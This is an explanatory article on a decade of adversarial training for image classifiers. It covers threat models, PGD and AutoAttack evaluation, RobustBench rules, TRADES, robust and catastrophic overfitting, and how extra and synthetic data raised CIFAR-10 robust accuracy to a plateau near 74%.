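# A decade of adversarial training in image classifiers and the plateau in robust accuracy

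## What is robust accuracy and how is it measured?

An image classifier labels what a picture shows, choosing from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong, and the change can be too faint for people to notice. Robust accuracy, the usual measure of how well a classifier withstands such changes, is the share of test images it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried, with every change kept within an agreed limit. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. Researchers have tried to close that gap mainly through adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns.

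### Images as numbers

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which multiply these numbers by adjustable weights, add up the results, pass the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeat this over many layers. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. For each batch of labelled images, the training software computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which is computed in the same way.

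Most research on robust accuracy uses the CIFAR-10 dataset. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 are for testing. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. Papers often divide these by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1.

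ImageNet is larger and harder. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in common use, which has 1,000 classes, including 120 dog breeds. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and image search engines and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. A hand check of 1,500 test images found five labelling errors.

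### The discovery and the linear explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. To find one, they looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make the network give x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation algorithm, which found an adversarial example for every image they tried on each network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled randomly chosen photographs all as "ostrich" after changes that averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255.

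Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. A second network of a different size also misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial images made against one small network, but it made no errors on images with somewhat stronger random noise.

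An early guess put the blame on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for nearly the opposite cause, and their argument is easiest to follow in a model with no layers at all. Suppose the model multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds up the products, and that a positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". An attacker may change each value by at most ε. To push the total down, the attacker lowers every value whose weight is positive and raises every value whose weight is negative. Each change moves the total by ε times the size of that weight, and all of them push the same way, so the total moves by

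ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of values. Take ε = 8/255, about 0.031, and m = 0.05. The sizes of the weights sum to 153.6 and the total moves by 4.8. In logistic regression, which turns such a total into a probability, a score of 2.4 stands for 92% confidence in "cat". After the attack the score is −2.4 and the confidence is 8%. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by coin toss, the changes would mostly have cancelled, and the typical shift (for weights of equal size) would have been ε · m · √n, or about 0.09. The difference is a factor of √3,072, roughly 55, and it grows with the number of pixels.

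Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate went from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, a budget that is generous but leaves the digits legible. For deep networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method, which treats the loss as if it were linear around the image and takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, and only its sign matters, as in the linear model. On a CIFAR-10 network, the method produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the network assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

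The method works, but real networks are less linear than the explanation requires. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the explanation depends on an image and its adversarial counterpart lying in the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that the path between them crossed many pieces. The combined effect of many small input changes is still a good explanation for why high-dimensional inputs are fragile, but a single straight step will often miss the worst image within the allowed distance.

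### The threat model

A claim of robustness means little unless its author states what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this statement the threat model and divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A limit can also be too loose, since an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

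In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker tries to make the classifier give any wrong label. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in an image at once, each by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, or about 3% of the range. This limit is a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. The ImageNet test allows 4/255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers chose these budgets so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the budget.

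The attacker has white-box access, meaning they know the model's full design and all its weights. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A practical reason for the assumption is that white-box access permits the strongest attacks, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that these give the most accurate measurement.

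The ℓ∞ budget is an artificial limit. A real attacker could rotate the picture, paste a sticker on the object or change the lighting. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the budget because a model that fails under such a tight and simple limit will almost certainly fail under realistic ones, and because the precise definition lets researchers compare results. A model must therefore pass the test to be robust in the wider sense, but passing doesn't prove that it is.

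### Projected gradient descent

The basic attack under this threat model is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It replaces the one large step of the fast gradient sign method with many small ones, and recomputes the gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) ),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π, the projection, moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge. For CIFAR-10 they used a step of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8, from a random starting point within the budget. With invented values for three pixels, one step runs as follows.

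| Original value | Permitted range | Value before the step | Gradient | After a step of 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.004 | 129 | 128 |
| 60 | 52 to 68 | 61 | −0.0001 | 59 | 59 |
| 252 | 244 to 255 | 251 | +0.02 | 253 | 253 |

The gradients differ in size by a factor of 200, but every value moves by 2 levels because the update uses only the gradient's sign. The pixel that started at 120 would have ended 9 levels above its original value, so the projection lowers it to 128.

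An attack that takes several small steps can find errors that a one-step attack misses. Mądry and colleagues tested this on a network trained to resist PGD. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Using only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points.

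Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients could lower accuracy much further than PGD. They based this on restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images; the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network, but it did poorly as a general rule for testing other people's defenses, and that failure led to the present standard.

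### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the loss it maximises. Researchers testing their own defenses also had to choose the attack's settings, and a poor choice made the defense look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings.

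Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.

A second run of APGD uses a different loss because cross-entropy can leave the attack with no direction to follow. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its decisions. The new loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the correct class's lead over its highest-scoring rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so scaling all the scores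 does not change it. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% with the new loss.

The FAB attack (for "fast adaptive boundary") searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change fits the budget. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, only the network's output scores, which it checks up to 5,000 times per image, so it is useful against networks whose gradients mislead the other attacks. Results on a 2020 defense by Xiao and colleagues show the value of combining attacks. The defense's clean accuracy was 79.28%. FAB did not lower it, the better APGD run reduced it to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

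AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the images that withstood the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models that use no randomness. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of the reference benchmark.

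### The rules of RobustBench

That benchmark is RobustBench, whose maintainers run AutoAttack on the models that researchers submit. Croce and colleagues set three conditions for entry. The classifier must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, which excludes, for example, models that first round pixel values to a few coarse levels. It must return the same output each time for the same image. It also may not run an optimisation procedure while it classifies, since attackers can then compute gradients only with a great deal of computation, if at all. The banned features tend to defeat standard attacks without removing the adversarial examples. The maintainers admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but accept this so that people can trust the scores.

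Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained weights; the maintainers mark an entry without weights as unverified. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, a sign that the gradients are unreliable. Anyone may then submit an adaptive attack, which is designed for that particular defense using knowledge of how it works. The leaderboard shows the AutoAttack score beside the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest any attack has produced.

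### Why a score can only fall

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which every possible change within the budget leaves the label correct. If the budget lets each color value move up to 8 levels up or down, the value can take up to 17 settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has as many as 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered versions, which is too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Random sampling is no substitute because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

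An attack proves that an image is not robust if it finds an adversarial example, but failing to find one does not prove that the image is robust, because the search may have been too weak. AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues released, which means the network still classified 4,404 of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed, so 44.04% is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

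A stronger or better-adapted attack can lower a model's measured robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times on the defense by Xiao and colleagues and lowered its score from 18.50% to 7.40%. On RobustBench, MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the highest score on the leaderboard, but an attack that accounts for its special component lowers it to 73.10% and second place. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when someone attacked it with images made against the network it was built from.

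A careless test also overstates robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from a lighter version of AutoAttack, with fewer steps, three of the four attacks and a quarter of the test images, and its scores are about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's. Faulty software can cause much larger errors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that all of them together achieved. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another.

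For networks that meet the entry rules, though, the corrections are mostly small, and old and new entries face the same budget and attacks, so the leaderboard is an unusually clear record of progress on one fixed problem. The network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leader, as of April 2026, reaches 73.71%, which is still about twenty points below its clean accuracy. Thousands of papers were published between the two.

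## How does adversarial training work and what does it cost?

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights to keep its loss small on the worst version of each training image that an attacker could make within the perturbation budget, whereas ordinary training reduces the loss on the images as they are. Each adversarial training step takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one, and the resulting network is usually less accurate on unaltered images.

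### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one formula:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes δ that the perturbation budget permits. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on one image with the weights fixed. E averages these worst cases over all images, and the outer minimum is the lowest average that any choice of weights can achieve. A network whose average is near zero would resist almost every permitted attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

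Similar formulas had appeared earlier. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) credits Huang and colleagues with posing the min-max problem in 2015, and Shaham and colleagues with treating it as robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics concerned with optimising for the worst case. Both groups approximated the inner maximum with a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which approximates it much more closely.

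### One training step

In their CIFAR-10 recipe, the training software takes a batch of labelled images and attacks each one with seven steps of PGD while keeping the weights fixed. It computes the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, then updates the weights as in ordinary training. It discards the attacked images because they were made against the old weights. When the same image comes up again, the software attacks it from a new random starting point.

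The worst image changes along with the weights, so this procedure might not lower the worst-case loss. To justify it, Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the gradient computed at the worst image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, because the small shift in which image is worst has no first-order effect on the loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold here, since neural networks are functions with kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In the experiments, however, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

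The main CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet, a standard image classifier, with its layers made ten times wider. Its clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues called the gain in robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected larger networks to do better.

Robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary, the surface where the network's output switches from one class to another, than ordinary classification does. An ordinary classifier only has to put each training image on the correct side, while a robust one has to put the whole box of permitted changes around each image there. A simple boundary that separates the images may cut through many of the boxes. Mądry and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks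 trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

### TRADES and the weight β

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's errors under attack into images it gets wrong even without an attack and images it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change can push them across. For the network of Mądry and colleagues under twenty-step PGD, the first group is 12.7% of test images and the second is 41.5%.

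Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. In a common notation, which *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also uses, the loss for one image is

L(f(x), y) + β · KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ).

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. In the second, p(x) and p(x′) are the network's class probabilities for the clean and attacked images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. PGD chooses x′ to maximize this term. The weight β sets how much the term counts in the total loss (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ).

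To illustrate the effect of β, suppose a classifier that labels images as cat or dog is given a picture of a cat, and training could produce either of two sets of weights.

| Weights | Probability of "cat", clean image | Probability of "cat", attacked image | Loss with β = 0.1 | Loss with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 5.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

With β = 0.1, the weights in row A have the lower loss, even though the attack changes the prediction from cat to dog. With β = 5, the weights in row B have the lower loss. With these weights, the model still predicts cat under attack, but it is less confident on the clean image. Across a whole dataset, this lower confidence reduces clean accuracy.

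Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 44.7% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it further to 5 increased robust accuracy to only 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy to 81.7%. The first increase added about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, and the second added just over one. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network.

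### Robust overfitting

Much of that nine-point gain depended on when training stopped. Ordinary networks can usually keep training without getting worse on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do get worse, and named the effect robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the size of the weight updates after 100 passes through the training set and again after 150. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Robust accuracy also dropped from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet, where they continued training a released model.

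TRADES overfits in the same way. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. The published 56.6% came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Plain adversarial training, also stopped at its best point and tested with the same attack, scored 57.7%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the gains that newer training algorithms had reported over the 2017 method. They chose these checkpoints using test images, which can inflate results, but a check on a smaller network suggests that this mattered little. On that network, choosing the stopping point with 1,000 held-out training images gave 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint on the test set.

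They also tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting on this smaller network, including penalising large weights, blanking out patches of the images and blending pairs of images. None of these beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Larger networks overfitted too, though their best checkpoints were better than the smaller network's. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier gave a clear improvement, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

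### The collapse of one-step training

The attack takes up most of the computing time, so researchers have long wanted to train with the one-step fast gradient sign method instead of PGD. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) reported that a CIFAR-10 network trained on full-size single steps from the clean image had a clean accuracy of 85.2% but a robust accuracy of 0.00% under PGD. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting, and it happens suddenly. In a run that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, accuracy under PGD plunged around the thirteenth pass through the data while accuracy under the weaker one-step attack jumped, because the network had overfitted to that attack.

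A full-size step from the clean image moves nearly every colour value up or down by 8 levels, so the network rarely trains on smaller changes. Wong and colleagues found that successful attacks on collapsed networks used more of these smaller changes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking, in which training reshapes the loss until its gradient no longer points towards harmful changes and the one-step attack stops finding them.

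Wong and colleagues prevented the collapse by starting each attack from a random point within the budget and taking a step of 10 levels. The resulting network had a robust accuracy of 46.1%. The fix is sensitive to step size, since a step of 16 levels brought the collapse back. As a safeguard, they also suggested running a short PGD attack on one training batch after each pass and stopping training if accuracy plunges.

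Their paper is best known for fast training. Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, matching the published 2017 score, while the original code of Mądry and colleagues needed about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a different network, a faster training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic rather than from the one-step attack. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17 minutes and, when given 69 minutes, 50.7%, well above the best one-step result.

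The random start also stops working at larger budgets, and later researchers looked for more reliable fixes. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several. N-FGSM uses a stronger perturbation and doesn't project it back into the budget. FGSM-MEP starts each attack from information saved in earlier passes. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at clean and attacked images similar, but it takes more computation.

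Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, linked the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few colour values. They measured concentration with a participation ratio,

PR = (Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image matter equally, the ratio is 3,072, and if only one matters it is 1. The sign step moves every value by the same amount, so it fits an evenly spread gradient well. The cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is √(PR/3,072). With a ratio of 31, the cosine is 0.1 and the angle is 84 degrees, so the step is nearly at right angles to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In their experiments the ratio dropped sharply just as the collapse began.

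Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy makes the size of each value's change depend more on the size of its gradient when the gradient is concentrated. On ImageNet with a budget of 6/255, robust accuracy was 0.08% with plain one-step training, 17.1% with N-FGSM and 19.8% with the new method. The method takes 1.02 times as much computation as plain one-step training. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, it reached 49.6% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, within half a point of the best one-step methods. In runs of 200 passes, Mehouachi and Jabari saw no sudden collapse, but the slower robust overfitting remained. Work on the collapse continues in *SORA* (2026), which includes plain one-step training as a baseline for judging how well other methods overcome it.

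### The computing cost of a training step

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the computation in a modern training step that uses ten steps of PGD and the TRADES loss. Their unit is one forward pass, the computation that turns an image into class scores. In ordinary training, the backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about two units. An attack's backward pass takes about one, because it needs gradients only for the pixels and not for the weights.

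| Part of the training step | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scores for the attack to compare with | 0 | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each forward and backward | 0 | 20 |
| Forward passes for the loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

The figures in the last two rows double because the TRADES loss uses both the clean and the attacked version of each image. The total is nine times that of an ordinary step. By the same count, the seven-step recipe of Mądry and colleagues takes 17 units, just under six times an ordinary step.

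"Free" adversarial training avoids most of the extra computation by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. It repeats every batch several times so the attack can build up. Wong and colleagues found that the faster schedule helped free training less than it helped PGD training, and that the two took about the same time to reach 45% robust accuracy.

### The cost in clean accuracy

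Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. One of the two CIFAR-10 tests uses the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value.

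| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The gap to the best ordinary model overstates how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, because the record holders often have different and stronger designs. The matched comparison is fairer but rough, because for 94 models Bunzel found no published score for the same architecture and used a related one. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable, since all 30 of its matches are exact, while the CIFAR-100 figure for exact matches comes from only ten models. The CIFAR-10 figure agrees with the direct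 test by Mądry and colleagues, whose network lost 7.9 points when they switched from ordinary to adversarial training. About a quarter of the robust models in the main CIFAR-10 test also trained on extra data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and made the loss from adversarial training look smaller.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 were on average 25 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model of that year, and those from 2024 were less than 14 points behind. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the average gap shrank from 12 points to 8 over the same years.

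## How far has robust accuracy risen since 2017?

The best robust accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test rose from 44.04% in 2017 to 73.71% in 2024, and RobustBench listed no higher score in April 2026. A better training loss brought one of the early gains. Most of the later gains came from larger networks and many more training images, first photographs from the web and then images from generative models.

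### The CIFAR-10 record

The TRADES loss raised the record to 53.08% in 2019. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon et al., 2019) then added unlabelled web photographs to the training set. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) kept the photographs, used a larger network and made several small changes to training. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) added a technique that mixes training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) replaced the photographs with 50 million synthetic images from a generative model. *Robust Principles* (Peng et al., 2023) changed the network's design, and Bartoldson and colleagues set the leaderboard's current record with 300 million synthetic images.

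| Year | Work | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | Training against PGD |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 84.92% | 53.08% | TRADES loss |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 89.69% | 59.53% | 500,000 web photographs |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | 91.10% | 65.87% | Larger network, weight averaging, smoother activation |
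| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 92.23% | 66.56% | Mixing of training images |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% | Modified architecture |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million better synthetic images, larger network, longer training |

The record rose by 15.5 points from 2017 to 2019 (about 7.7 points a year), by 7.0 points from 2019 to 2021 (about 3.5 a year) and by 7.2 points from 2021 to 2024 (about 2.4 a year). The leaderboard's record did not change in the two years after April 2024.

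Clean accuracy also rose, by almost nine points between TRADES and the current record. The later gains in robustness therefore did not come from giving up clean accuracy, which is what happens when a researcher raises the TRADES weight β.

### Extra photographs

Robust overfitting suggests that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are too few for a robust network. Carmon and colleagues took more from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection that CIFAR-10 came from. These images had no reliable labels, so they labeled them with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, then trained the robust network on the original and new images together.

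Gowal and colleagues measured how much the extra photographs help when nothing else about the method changes. They trained a 28-layer network ten times with plain adversarial training and averaged the results. Robust accuracy was 50.80% with CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41% with the extra photographs, a gain of 7.6 points, which was far more than any other single change in their study produced.

The choice of photographs also mattered. Gowal and colleagues rebuilt the extra set by removing copies of test images, scoring the remaining photographs with an ordinary classifier and keeping the highest-scoring ones for each class. Robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 photographs, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance. Photographs further down the ranking look less and less like any CIFAR-10 class, so the useful ones run out quickly.

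### Small changes that add up

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which details of training matter. The table shows how many percentage points each of several changes added when tested separately.

| Change | Gain with CIFAR-10 only | Gain with extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES in place of plain adversarial training | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight averaging | 1.4 | 0.7 |
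| SiLU activation in place of ReLU | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A deeper, narrower network with similar training time | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ.

With τ = 0.995, the copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last 200 steps. The researchers test this copy, but it takes no part in training. Its robust accuracy stays near the peak for about 25 passes through the data, so the exact stopping point matters less than it does for the ordinary weights, whose robust accuracy drops soon after peaking.

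The activation is the simple nonlinear function between layers. ReLU, the usual choice, turns every negative number into zero, so its graph has a sharp corner at zero. SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), has a similar shape without the corner. Other smooth functions did not help consistently, so smoothness alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

With extra photographs, combining the best settings gave a robust accuracy of 65.88%, 6.35 points above Carmon and colleagues' result. About half of that rise came from the training changes, since a network the same size as theirs reached 62.80%. The rest came from raising the number of weights from 36 million to 267 million.

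Data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, took longer to improve robust accuracy. Rice and colleagues had found that no form of it beat early stopping, but *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) showed that it helps when combined with weight averaging. One augmentation technique, CutMix, replaces part of one training image with part of another. Augmentation slows overfitting, so versions of the model from different moments of training are about equally accurate, but they misclassify different images. Averaging their weights works a little like taking a vote. The combination added 2.87 percentage points to the 57.20% that Gowal and colleagues had reached without extra photographs.

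This result of about 60% is still close to the limit for networks trained only on CIFAR-10's own images. The best such entry on RobustBench, from 2024, scores 58.09%. New losses, schedules and augmentations therefore added between five and seven points to the 2019 TRADES score in five years. Methods that also added images and used larger networks gained more than twenty points over the same period.

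### Synthetic images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, so it can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Rebuffi and colleagues used one to make a million CIFAR-10-like images and combined them with CutMix. Their network reached 64.20% robust accuracy without any outside photographs, 7.06 points more than the best earlier network under the same restriction.

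Wang and colleagues used almost the same training procedure with a newer diffusion model. Its images look no different from the older model's to a person, but they match real images better on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), with a score of 1.82 compared with 3.28. FID compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike.

Wang and colleagues trained the 28-layer network with different numbers of synthetic images to find out how many it needs. Every epoch used 50,000 images regardless of the pool's size, so each row of the table represents the same amount of training.

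| Synthetic images available | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million images added nine points, and the next 49 million added only 1.2. With 500,000 or more images, the gap between the two columns disappears, which means the network no longer overfits.

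Once overfitting was gone, longer training and larger networks became worthwhile. Without synthetic images, extending training from 400 passes to 800 lowered robust accuracy from 44.89% to 44.58%. With 20 million synthetic images, extending it from 400 passes to 2,400 raised robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. In a separate comparison with a million synthetic images, enlarging the network from 36 million weights to 267 million added 2.2 points. The 70.69% record used the larger network, 50 million synthetic images and 2,000 passes.

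Image quality had a large effect on robust accuracy only when it was low. When the diffusion model took five steps, its images had an FID of 35.54, and training on a million of them gave 57.78% robust accuracy, which was still better than training without generated images. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised robust accuracy to 62.81%. Twenty steps gave an FID of 1.82 and robust accuracy of 63.35%.

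Some of the earlier improvements no longer helped after the change. With a million synthetic images, CutMix reduced robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.81%. CutMix and synthetic images both counter overfitting, so the overlap in their benefits is unsurprising, although Rebuffi and colleagues had found that the two worked well together with an older generator and a larger network.

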